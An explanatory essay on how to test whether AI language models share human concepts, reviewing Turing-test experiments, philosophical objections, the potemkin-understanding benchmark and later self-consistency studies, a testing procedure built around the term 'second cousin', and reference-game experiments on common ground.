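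Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. They gave this reason for 23 verdicts on single answers, and only 2 of those verdicts were correct. The model had usually written the colloquial answer. Segersven and Henttonen counted the overall result as a pass because the judges did no better than chance, but this is weak evidence with so few judges. Getting 17 out of 33 right is compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 68%. The model also knew how long the human's answer was and matched it, which removed one possible clue.

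Wellyanto and colleagues tested something harder, whether a machine can pass as a particular person to people who know them. They built a system from ten years of one author's private messages. When the system and the author's friends each imitated the author, judges picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When the system competed against the author, they picked the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance.

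A system can imitate a person's manner without giving the answers that person would give. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a set of 19 studies in which other researchers gave language models more than 500 survey answers from each participant, then compared the models' new answers with the participant's own. The average correlation was only 0.20, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

### Seeming human and sharing a concept

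These experiments measured whether a system seems human, so a tester can learn little from the score about whether the system shares a particular concept. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score by changing how it wrote, but an instruction to use slang is unlikely to have changed which relatives the model counts as second cousins.

The lower half of the table supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, although GPT-4o can explain what a second cousin is and ELIZA can't. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they thought it too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Others chose a witness because it didn't know something they thought any AI should know, and this was one of the more reliable reasons. A system will therefore sometimes do worse on such a test because it has the concept.

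Jones and Bergen conclude that a witness's score depends on how well it fits the judge's idea of a human, which would explain how GPT-4.5 could beat real people. (Training on human ratings may also make models especially good at giving judges what they expect.)

The conversations were also too short to test any one concept. A typical conversation in the five-minute games had eight messages, about four of them from the judge, and most judges used theirs for small talk. Even if all four had been random questions about second cousins, and the system had answered them all correctly, the 95% upper bound on its rate of disagreement would be 53%. With eleven correct answers, about as many as fit into the fifteen-minute games, the bound would be 24%.

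Segersven and Henttonen defend the test on a different ground. They argue that passing as a member of a community ordinarily takes a lot of unspoken knowledge, which critics underrate when they call it surface mimicry. They are probably right about ordinary words in ordinary settings. A system that chats with a stranger for fifteen minutes without a noticeable misuse must handle the typical cases of hundreds of concepts much as people do. But Anna and Ben would both pass as human even though they disagree about adopted cousins.

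### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even passing a conversational test perfectly would not show that a machine is intelligent. He imagined programmers who write down all the sensible conversations that two people could type in an hour and store them in a machine. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. Every reply is sensible, but Block said that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking.

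Nobody could build this machine, because it would have to store too many replies. If the judge has only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, a conversation in which the judge speaks four times requires a reply to each of 1,000⁴ sequences, or a trillion. One in which the judge speaks eleven times requires 10³³. Block knew this and thought it irrelevant, since he was attacking the view that intelligence consists in being able to behave in a certain way, and a counterexample to that view only has to be conceivable. But a judge who meets a real machine can rule out a complete table of replies because of its size, so a long and varied conversation is some evidence that the machine works out its answers in another way.

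Block's argument is a weaker objection to conversational tests of whether a system shares a concept than to tests of whether it thinks. His machine would judge whether someone is a second cousin just as its programmers would, in any case that can be described in an hour of typing. If sharing a concept means agreeing on its use closely enough for some purpose, the machine shares the concept for any purpose that an hour's conversation can serve. This sounds odd only because we also expect someone who has a concept to be thinking.

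A more modest version of his worry applies to real systems. Language models have been trained on many discussions of whether a monk is a bachelor, and might reproduce the usual answer without being able to judge an unfamiliar case. Jones and Bergen favour open conversation partly because a judge can invent questions on the spot, whereas a fixed list may have been in a model's training data. This advantage disappears if judges ask the same questions as everyone else.

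### Words and the things they stand for

Hilary Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), considered what he called a Turing test for reference, which uses the same game to decide whether a machine's words refer to things in the world, as ours do. He thought that a machine could pass and still refer to nothing, because a machine that only exchanges text lacks the language entry rules and language exit rules that people follow. Entry rules take people from seeing an apple to saying "I see an apple", and exit rules take them from saying "I'm going to buy some apples" to going out and buying them.

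Putnam considered the reply that the machine is connected to apples through its programmers, who have seen some. He thought this connection was too weak, because the machine would keep talking about apples in the same way if all apples disappeared.

This part of the argument fits current systems less well. A language model trained on next year's writing would pick up the news about the apples. Many systems also have something like entry and exit rules, since they accept pictures and can place orders online. And a philosopher who thinks that deferring to a community is enough for reference won't require the system to have any contact with apples. But Putnam was right that talk alone can't settle whether a system's words refer. Two systems could produce the same transcript when only one of them has a camera, and the judge couldn't tell which was which.

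Donald Davidson made a related objection in *Turing's Test* (1990). The judge reads the machine's replies as English and so assumes that its words mean what they usually mean. To check this, Davidson argued, the judge would have to see the speaker use the words while dealing with objects they can both observe, as the interpreter of "Es regnet" could watch the rain. Turing had wanted to separate people's intellectual capacities from their physical ones, but Davidson denied that there is a sharp line between them.

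For a concept such as "cup", the judge should show the system some vessels, because a judge who describes one as "rather wide, with a handle" has already done part of the sorting. Second cousins can't be identified by looking at them, so the judge can type out a family tree and lose almost nothing, provided that the system's understanding of words such as "parent" and "adopt" is not in doubt.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad extended Turing's test to robots. His published dialogue *Chatting with ChatGPT-4 About Symbol Grounding, Turing Testing, Zombies, Uncomplementable Categories* summarises the levels of the extended test. A system passes T2 if nobody can tell its use of language from a human's. To pass T3, it must also deal with the physical world as a human does, for instance by recognising a cat and stroking it. T4 also requires the processes inside its head and body to be indistinguishable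 from a human's.

T3 would supply the evidence that Davidson wanted. But it still tests whether the system is like a human overall, so it has the original game's weakness as a test for a single concept. A robot could fail because it strokes cats clumsily, even though it picks out exactly the animals that we call cats. Another could pass after years among people and still leave adopted children out of a will.

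### French's rating games

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), Robert French proposed questions that he thought would always expose a machine that had not lived a human life. The questions probe people's unconscious associations. In one game, the judge asks both witnesses to rate invented words from 0 to 10 for a particular use, such as "Flugblogs" as the name of a new breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the surname of a glamorous film star or a child's name for a teddy bear. Most people would find Flugblogs unappetising, perhaps because it sounds like "ugly" and "blob", though they might struggle to explain their rating. In another game, the witnesses rate ordinary things in unusual roles, such as pens as weapons or dry leaves as hiding places.

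The judge has put the same questions to a sample of people beforehand. The witness whose ratings fit theirs better is probably the human.

French meant this as a criticism of Turing's test. He compared it to a test for flight devised by people who have only seen seagulls fly, and who therefore reject anything that doesn't fly like a seagull. A being with a different body and history would fail the rating games even if it were intelligent. But the games are more useful than small talk for finding out whether a system shares human concepts, because they cover cases that the two sides have probably never discussed, and the answers are compared with a survey instead of with one judge's impression.

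French's claim that only human experience could supply the associations has not held up well. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), Peter Turney tried a sample of French's questions on a simple program that counted how often words occurred together on about 350 million web pages. He reported plausible answers. French and Christophe Labiouse replied the same year that the program failed on other simple questions, because such counts miss how the things the words stand for are related.

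Language models pick up much more from text than Turney's program did. In *Do Large Language Models Resemble Humans in Language Use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2024) ran 12 standard experiments from the psychology of language on ChatGPT and found the human pattern in 10 of them. For example, ChatGPT gave unfamiliar words different meanings depending on their form, as people do. French's invented words test a similar ability, but his judge would be stricter and also compare the exact ratings.

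Questions about human experience gave mixed results in the conversational experiments. Jones and Bergen suggest that such questions caught few machines because the training text contains so many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Segersven and Henttonen recount an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers may write less about these things than people write about love. If so, testers should look for failures on experiences that are common but rarely written about.

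### Testing one capacity at a time

Bonard suggests dropping the overall verdict and testing the particular abilities that communication requires. He starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's view that people communicate by making their intentions open. If Ludo secretly leaves Merel's handkerchief at a murder scene, he may make the detective suspect her without telling him anything. But if the detective asks who did it, and Ludo looks him in the eye and throws the handkerchief down, Ludo is telling him that Merel did it.

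Once people recognise that someone intends to communicate, they can work out more than the words literally mean. For example, Adrien asks whether Joe brought beer to the party, and Pauline answers, "He forgot his wallet." Adrien assumes that her answer is relevant and concludes that there is no beer.

In Bonard's method, researchers first use the best available theory of communication to list the mental capacities that communication requires. They then find or design a behavioural test for each capacity and give these tests to the AI system. Performing as well as people do would be evidence that the system can genuinely communicate with them. Bonard's provisional list includes meaning something by a sign, sharing common ground (what speakers know, believe or assume together), inferring unstated meanings as Adrien did, and mastering the relevant concepts.

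One existing test checks whether someone can keep track of what other people believe. Sally puts her candy in a box and leaves, and someone moves it to a basket while she is away. A person who keeps track of her belief will say that she will look in the box. Bonard reports that in late 2023 most researchers still doubted that language models had a humanlike version of this ability, and that the models of the time also had difficulty with unstated meanings. Those results are too old to be strong evidence about current systems.

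The method works even when nobody understands a system's internals, and a failure shows which ability is missing. But researchers designed most of these tests for people. A child who answers the question about Sally can usually also predict where a friend will look for a lost toy, whereas a language model may know only the story. Bonard accepts that the conclusion can be no more certain than the theory and the tests behind it, and recommends gathering evidence from many tests.

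He also asks for more than some testers need. Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, argues that an exchange with a language model is a real conversation even if the model has no intentions of its own, because what each side says changes what the other says next. Denis adds that this doesn't show that the model understands, or that it commits itself to anything when it produces the words of a promise. A lawyer who uses a system to sort claims under a will doesn't need to know whether it communicates in Grice's sense, as long as it sorts the claims correctly.

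The last item on Bonard's list, mastering a concept, is the one that matters to the lawyer. The tests Bonard mentions for it are very broad. BIG-bench, for example, has 204 tasks on subjects from childhood development to physics. A high score on tests like this would be little evidence that the system understands "second cousin", so the lawyer would still have to ask it what the term means and then give it cases to decide.

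## Asking for a definition and then for its use

A teacher can check whether a student understands "haiku" by asking what the word means and then asking which of several poems are haikus. If the student defines the word well, many teachers will skip the second question. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) worked out what a teacher has to assume about students to skip that question safely, and then tested whether the assumption holds for language models.

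### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a way of sorting strings of text. Let *X* be the set of all strings relevant to the concept, which for "haiku" includes poems and possible definitions of the word. An interpretation is a function *f* : *X* → {0, 1} that maps accepted strings to 1 and rejected strings to 0. One interpretation, *c*, is correct. The set *F*ₕ contains every interpretation that a human might have, so each member other than *c* is a way for a human to misunderstand the concept.

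A keystone is a set of strings *S* such that if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*. In other words, a human who gets all of *S* right must have the correct interpretation. *S* must also be minimal, meaning it loses this property if we drop any string from it.

Keystones can be small only because people misunderstand concepts in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one poem is enough to reveal the mistake.

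A model has potemkin understanding if it gets the whole keystone right but interprets the concept incorrectly. Each string it then gets wrong is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

#### A test that seventeen crows defeat

The paper defines a haiku as a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables, though many poets are less strict. Suppose that people misunderstand the word in only three ways: some think the middle line has eight syllables, some accept any poem of three lines, and some accept any poem of seventeen syllables. Then imagine a system with a misreading that no human has. It counts syllables correctly, except that it treats a number written in digits as one syllable.

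The table shows how each of them would judge three poems. The third poem is "17 crows wait / on the fence beside the road / for the bus to come", which has five, seven and five syllables when read aloud.

| Interpretation | Lines of 5, 7 and 5 | Lines of 6, 6 and 5 | The crows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | yes |
| Human: middle line has eight syllables | no | no | no |
| Human: any three lines | yes | yes | yes |
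| Human: any seventeen syllables | yes | yes | yes |
| Machine: digits count as one syllable | yes | no | no |

The 5-7-5 poem and the 6-6-5 poem together form a keystone for humans. Anyone who expects eight syllables in the middle line will misjudge the first, and everyone else who is wrong will misjudge the second, so a tester doesn't need to ask a human about the crow poem. The machine judges both poems correctly but then rejects the crow poem, because it counts three syllables in the first line. It would also pass if the tester asked only for a definition, since it would say "five, seven and five" like anyone else.

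A tester who has thought of digits can add the crows example to the test. But the next system may fail on abbreviations, and the tester has no list of the ways machines can misunderstand "haiku".

#### When a human test is good enough

Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystones are a valid test for language models if *F*ₘ, the set of interpretations that language models can have, equals *F*ₕ. This condition is stronger than necessary, because the test only requires every interpretation in *F*ₘ to be in *F*ₕ. A model that passes the keystone then has an interpretation in *F*ₕ that agrees with *c* on all of *S*, and by the definition of a keystone, only *c* does. For example, if people made the seventeen-syllable mistake but no model did, the two sets would differ, but the test would work just as well.

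Some non-human misreadings are harmless too, because the keystone questions expose them. For example, a system that accepted only poems of a hundred lines would fail on the 5-7-5 poem. The dangerous misreadings are those that no human has and that still give the right answer to every keystone question.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) suggests that language models can vary less than people in how they interpret a rule. Three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar examination. Where the regulations left a marking rule open, the examiners split between two coherent readings. Twenty-two of the models followed the reading that two of the examiners shared, or came close to it, and none consistently followed the other. Models like these might be easier to test than examiners, but they would serve anyone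 who preferred the minority reading badly.

The framework also assumes that a single correct interpretation exists. This is reasonable for "second cousin" once a lawyer has settled how to treat adoption. But people apply a word like "cup" too differently for any one function to be *c*.

### Thirty-two concepts put to use

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins in seven models from 2024 or early 2025: Llama-3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Each model defined 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques such as slant rhyme, nine came from game theory, and eleven were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already put into it). The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2% of them.

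The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- In the classification task, they said whether examples were genuine. Each literary or game theory concept had ten examples, half of them genuine. For the biases, the models read 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and said whether the writer showed each of two biases. Three psychologists judged every case, and the majority's verdict counted as correct.
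- In the generation task, they wrote new examples under extra constraints. A literary example might have to involve friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
- In the editing task, they changed something so that it became an example or stopped being one. They might fill a gap in a poem, or add a line to a Reddit post that made a bias appear.

The potemkin rate is the share of questions a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate for that task to make guessing score 1. The models therefore got 27.5% of the classification questions wrong and 72.5% right. The researchers did not double the other two rates, so accuracy on those tasks was 60%.

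The averages hide large differences between the three subjects. The next table gives the share of correct answers in each subject, as an unweighted average of the seven models' published rates. The bottom row weights the subjects by how many answers each contributed.

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 73% | 60% | 66% |
| Game theory | 79% | 29% | 58% |
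| Psychological biases | 65% | 84% | 71% |
| All concepts | 72.5% | 60% | 60% |

The models were best at recognising examples from game theory and worst at writing them. The writing instructions are a more likely cause of this gap than a poorer understanding of game theory when writing. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, and a prompt on this concept could require a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and no number used twice. A person who understands the concept well could get this wrong on a first attempt.

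The order was reversed for the biases, where models wrote convincing examples but often disagreed with the psychologists about the Reddit posts. A majority of three can be two against one, so some of those disagreements may be over posts that also divide experts.

#### How people would have done

The argument works only if people who can define a concept can also use it. To address the worry that their tasks were too hard for people, Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes that no human who understood the concept would make. In one, GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then says that the word doesn't rhyme. The researchers chose these examples because they were striking, and they did not measure how often people fail the tasks.

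A human baseline matters more here than in most experiments. If some people can define "Pareto optimality" and still misjudge examples, then by the paper's definition a request to define it is not a keystone. A model that does the same would not show potemkin understanding, because people make that mistake too.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection and points out that students memorise definitions to pass exams. Its author still thinks that people would do better than the models did, and takes the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. (The post overcorrects for the doubling. It halves all three potemkin rates, although only the classification rate had a factor of two in it.)

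Other evidence suggests that definitions are not central to human concepts. In Durstewitz and Buehler's study, people's own definitions were a rather weak guide to how they sorted cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of chess, where many people know the rules but few can play out several moves in their heads.

#### Asking for more than a definition

A teacher might want a student to use the quadratic formula a few times, as well as define it, before trusting that the student understands it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated longer keystones, made up of the definition and several correct classifications, and checked whether a model that passed would also get ten further classification questions right. The longer keystones helped only modestly.

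This result says something about the kind of mistake the models were making. Two very different models would both score 72.5% on yes-or-no questions. One understands 45% of the concepts perfectly and guesses about the other 55%. The other gets 72.5% of the questions right on every concept. With the model that guesses, five correct answers in a row about a concept raise the chance that it understands that concept from 45% to 96%:

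0.45 / (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.96

Extra questions would help a great deal if a model consistently misread only a few concepts. With the evenly unreliable model, five correct answers don't change the chance of getting the next ten right, which stays at 0.725¹⁰, or 4%. The modest gains suggest that the real models were closer to the evenly unreliable one, with errors scattered over most concepts rather than concentrated in a few.

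### Grading its own answers

If a model's errors are scattered, it may not have a single interpretation of the concept. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether each was an instance of the concept. They called a model's disagreement with its earlier answer incoherence, and doubled the rate as before. The average score was 0.22, so models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and GPT-4o scored 0.64. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04 on game theory, slightly worse than chance.

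This check is useful because nobody has to know the right answer to run it. Its results are also hard to fit into the framework, which gives each model a single function *f*. A model that writes a slant rhyme and then denies that it is one has assigned both 1 and 0 to the same string.

#### A lower bound on what?

The researchers built a second automatic test on the same idea. They took questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five more questions about the same concept, answer them, and write a version of each answer with a subtle error. It then graded the answers without being told where they came from. Each unexpected grade counted as a potemkin. On average, 31% of the grades were unexpected, which gives a doubled rate of 0.62.

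Mancoridis and colleagues call this figure a lower bound on the true potemkin rate. They argue that whenever the model rejects its own answer, it has misunderstood the concept, either when it answered (if the answer was bad) or when it graded (if the answer was good). If the model approves a bad answer, the test misses the misunderstanding, so the true rate can only be higher.

This reasoning counts every error as a misunderstanding of the concept, but an error may have another cause, as the paper's own illustration about second cousins shows. A Claude model wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers, and answered that the two people are third cousins. The answer is correct, since the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both people, but the model marked it wrong when grading it. The model may have an odd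 concept of cousinhood, or it may have lost count of a generation, as people often do with family trees.

A further problem is that a model trying to plant an error may produce an answer that is still correct. If it then approves that answer, it has graded correctly, but the test records a potemkin. So 0.62 is a lower bound only on how often some step in the procedure failed, and the rate of conceptual misunderstanding could be well below it.

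#### Why o3-mini scored both 0.03 and 0.66

The model o3-mini contradicted itself least about its own examples and had a rate of 0.66 on the MMLU test. The LessWrong post describes a similar combination in other models trained to reason at length before answering, and its author asked whether anyone could explain it.

Part of the explanation may be that the two tests require different skills. Let *a* be the share of its good answers that a model rejects, and *b* the share of planted errors that it misses. With equal numbers of good answers and planted errors, the error rate is (*a* + *b*)/2, and the score is double that, or *a* + *b*. So a model that accepted all its good answers but missed two thirds of the subtle errors would score about 0.66. A proofreader with that record would be careless, but might still know what every word means. The incoherence test used only examples and non-examples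 of 32 named concepts, so it had no subtle errors to find.

More generally, *UQ* (2025), which studied models on unsolved questions, found that models that are better at answering questions are not always better at checking answers. For example, OpenAI's o3 checked answers better than Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not rank above it at answering.

A model may also rarely say things that it would accept. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, give the example of the noble gases. A model that has to name one will hardly ever say "oganesson", because the word is rare, but it may well accept oganesson as a correct answer. To compare the two fairly, they correct for rarity:

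corrected score = log *p*(answer when asked for a right one) − log *p*(same answer when asked for a wrong one)

A rare word has a low probability in both cases, so its rarity mostly cancels out. Rodriguez and colleagues then train models to make these scores agree with the models' own yes-or-no answers. This training makes a system more useful, but it also makes self-consistency weaker evidence for a tester, because the developers have trained for it directly.

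### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 32-concept benchmark on models released in 2026, so its potemkin rates may be a poor guide to current systems. The closest to a retest is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which covers ten models up to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5. It measures only self-consistency, using 12 tests and 491 concepts that the models picked out of exam questions.

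The scores run from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, so higher is now better. When models wrote an unusual but valid example of a concept and then judged it, they averaged 0.89, or agreement about 94% of the time. For invalid examples, they averaged 0.67. Models did no better than chance on one test, in which they wrote a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then had to notice that the reasoning was incomplete.

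GPT-4o, the most incoherent model tested in 2025, came close to a perfect score on several tests involving examples and properties. The prompts and concepts had changed, which suggests that these scores depend a good deal on how the tester asks. When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 tests five times each with the same prompts, about 8% of the results differed from the most common result for that test. Some of the 11% disagreement in the earlier study may therefore have been chance variation.

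Mancoridis and Hitzig mainly warn against relying on self-consistency. They found that more self-consistent models more often repeated mistakes from a collection that doctors had confirmed, even after allowing for the models' scores on medical exam questions. The relationship appeared across models but not within any one model, so it rests on a comparison of ten systems. It was also much weaker without the test about incomplete reasoning. One possible reason for the relationship is that some models approve almost anything, so they would often agree with themselves and also accept incomplete medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from real consistency.

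Consistency can't show that a system has the tester's concept. Anna never counts an adopted boy as a second cousin, so her answers would always be consistent, even if the tester does count him.

#### The gap between explaining and applying

Other recent work has found that models can often state something they fail to use. In *CORE* (2025), models correctly described the concept behind most of the mathematics exercises they had just failed. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested models on stories about what people know. A Llama model identified the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted or judged their behaviour correctly only 27.5% of the time. The gap for other models was as small as 21 percentage points, and both extra help in the prompt and further training closed part of it.

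*Agentic Large Language Models* lists three reasons researchers have proposed for such gaps: the model lacks the ability, has it but doesn't use it unprompted, or represents the right information but doesn't connect it to its behavior. The survey finds some support for the idea that models use what they know only when a question looks like one that calls for it. Models sometimes answer as if Sally were mistaken when a story resembles the one about her candy but she knows where the candy is.

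*KLEAR* (2026) comes closest to separating a lack of knowledge from a failure to apply it. Its Korean questions come in matched sets that require the same knowledge but make it increasingly hard to apply. As the difficulty rose, the share of three Korean models' errors that came from failing to apply the knowledge grew from 37% to 77%. The researchers also gave eight models the necessary knowledge in the prompt. The models then answered between 63% and 94% of the hardest questions correctly, and improved by a further 3 to 15 points when the prompt also explained how to apply the knowledge. So for some models, having a correct definition in the prompt is not enough to apply it correctly.

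### Are the mistakes human ones?

A gap between explaining and applying is a problem for keystones only if humans don't make the same mistakes. The evidence on this is weaker than the title of the potemkin paper suggests. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract, asserts that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, but gives no data.

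*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) found that, on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, models often choose the same wrong answers as students. When the smallest model tested chose a wrong option, it chose the one most popular with students 51.6% of the time, and the largest did so 59.3% of the time. Picking at random would give 33%. But this format can't reveal a misreading like the one about the crows, because a model can only choose among wrong answers that somebody has already written down.

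Philosophers test definitions by looking for counterexamples, such as a monk, who is unmarried but arguably not a bachelor. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), people and Claude Opus judged whether proposed counterexamples to definitions were valid. Claude accepted about twice as many as the average person, but it agreed with people about which ones were good roughly as well as they agreed with one another. People didn't agree very well, with pairs scoring between 0.10 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude looks like a lenient human judge here, so a tester could easily overlook how many more counterexamples it accepts.

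Before psychologists compare two groups' scores on a test, they check for measurement invariance, which means that the questions measure the same thing in both groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers should do the same before they apply human tests to AI systems. They would fit one statistical model to people's answers and another to the systems' answers, then check whether the parameters differ significantly. If they do, equal scores don't mean the same thing for people and AI systems. This check can find differences only on the questions in the test, so it would miss the crows unless the test included them.

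### A procedure for testers

These results suggest how the lawyer from the earlier example could test whether a system shares her concept of a second cousin. She should ask each question in a new conversation, so that the system can't copy its previous answers.

1. Ask for a definition. A wrong one ends the test, or at least shows what needs correcting. A right one should count for very little.
2. Write out family trees and ask whether two people in them are second cousins. Draw most of the cases at random from those that come up in practice, and add a separate sample for each doubtful kind, such as adopted children. The number of questions follows from the 3/*n* bound. About half of the right answers should be "no", since a system that always says "yes" would otherwise do well.
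3. Put some of the same cases in the form in which the system will meet them at work. Instead of asking whether Ben is a second cousin, ask who inherits under the will. A system may use what it knows only when the question mentions cousins.
4. Ask for new examples and for near misses, with no further constraints on theme or wording. Have a person check them, or a program that can trace a family tree.
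5. Show the system its own examples again, mixed with examples from other sources, and ask whether each is correct. If it approves nearly everything, its agreement with itself means nothing.
6. Give a sample of the cases to people who can define "second cousin". If they fail as often as the system does, the cases are too hard or the right answers are in doubt.
7. Examine every wrong answer. Ask the same question several times to see whether the error was a chance slip. Then put the definition in the prompt and ask again. If the answer is now right, the system failed to bring the definition to bear. If the error persists, change one detail of the family tree at a time until the answer changes.

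The last step takes the most work, but it can reveal misreadings that nobody thought to test for. If changing "adopted in 1987" to "adopted as a baby" changes the verdict, the lawyer has found a rule that none of her colleagues would have followed, and she can write new cases to find out which other verdicts it affects.

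## Working together on a task that needs shared meaning

A joint task can reveal a mistake without anyone having to compare the system's answers with the right ones, as the lawyer's procedure requires. Suppose Anna asks Ben to seat all her second cousins at one table and puts out eight chairs. Ben includes a boy whom her mother's first cousin adopted, but Anna didn't count him, so nine people arrive and both can see that something has gone wrong. A joint task also leaves less room for evasion, since the kind of replies ELIZA used to keep people talking would not have got the guests seated.

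Joint tasks can also test whether two partners are able to agree on a meaning for something that has no settled name.

### Common ground and the tangram experiment

People work together on such a task by adding to their common ground. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the psychologist Herbert Clark's definition of common ground as what all the speakers believe, know that the others believe, and recognise as a basis for what they do next. For example, even if Anna and Ben both know which cousin is the dentist, Anna can say "the dentist" only if she also knows that Ben knows.

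In 1991, Clark and Susan Brennan described how speakers build common ground, a process they called grounding. One person offers a description, and the other acts on it correctly, says "got it" or asks a question to show whether they understood. Both people put in only as much effort as their purpose requires. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Brennan co-wrote, contrasts air traffic controllers, who may need perfect accuracy, with people making polite conversation in a checkout line.

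Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs studied this process in 1986 with tangrams, figures that consist of simple geometric shapes and have no standard names. Junker and Zarrieß (2025) note in *SceneGram* that the same tangram can look like a crab, a sink or a space ship to different people. In the 1986 study, a director described the figures to a matcher, who had to identify them. The pair went through the same figures repeatedly, and their descriptions became shorter as they settled on names.

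Later experiments have repeated this result many times. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, give the example of "a dog smiling and looking left with its tail pointed up" being shortened to "happy dog". Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, report an experiment with students in which the average description fell from 20 words to 6 over five rounds, while accuracy rose from 81% to 93%. Tiredness doesn't explain the shortening, because when Ji and colleagues mixed in figures that came up only once, people mainly shortened their descriptions of the figures they had already discussed.

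Brennan and Clark call such a name a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two particular partners. A stranger could probably find the right figure from the long description of the dog, but "happy dog" works reliably only for someone who took part in the earlier rounds or happens to see the figure the same way.

### How to run a reference game

Researchers now use this design, called a reference game, to test AI systems that accept pictures as well as text. A tester can run one as follows:

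1. Choose a set of items that ordinary words don't easily tell apart. Zeng and colleagues used 12 baskets, and gave the matcher four extra ones so that the last choices would not be too easy.
2. Show both partners the items in different orders, so that nobody can say "the third one".
3. Mark one item for the director only, and have the director describe it.
4. Let the matcher ask questions and then choose.
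5. Tell both partners which item was the target and which one the matcher chose.
6. Go through all the items, shuffle them and start again, for about five rounds. If both partners' use of words is being tested, have them swap roles.

The tester records four things. Accuracy is the share of correct choices. Effort is the number of words and turns that each choice took. Stability is how far the partners keep to the same words for the same item, which Zeng and colleagues measure as follows:

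overlap = content words shared with the previous description / content words in the present description

Suppose the director says "leaping dancer with a diamond head and a long arm", and in the next round "leaping dancer, long arm". All four content words in the later description appear in the earlier one, so the overlap is 1. Jones and colleagues instead divide the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both descriptions, which gives 4/6 here if only content words are counted. Their measure drops whenever partners leave words out, so partners who repeat long descriptions score higher than those who shorten them.

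The last measure is repair, meaning what the partners do after a wrong choice. A good director keeps a description that worked and changes one that failed. A good matcher asks for clarification when a description fits two items.

### Models as directors and matchers

*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested five models using 54 recorded games in which people had described four similar photographs to each other over six rounds. When the models described the photographs, GPT-4 played the matcher. None shortened their descriptions without being told to. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on, and two open models mostly repeated theirs, even though those descriptions often failed. When the prompt asked for shorter messages, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude complied but kept introducing new words, so they never settled on a name for each photograph. They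 behaved like people only when the prompt also told them to reuse their earlier words.

The models did better as matchers. With the photographs reshuffled every time, GPT-4's accuracy was 89% in the first round and 91% in the last. GPT-4 and Claude both reached 100% in an easier version, where the photographs appeared once and kept the same labels throughout. Hua and Artzi point out that in this version the models may have matched a repeated phrase to its usual label, such as "B", without using the picture.

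Jones and colleagues had GPT-5 play with people and did not tell them whether their partner was human. Each pair played 50 turns, in five blocks that each used all ten tangrams once, and swapped roles every turn.

| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | about 30 |

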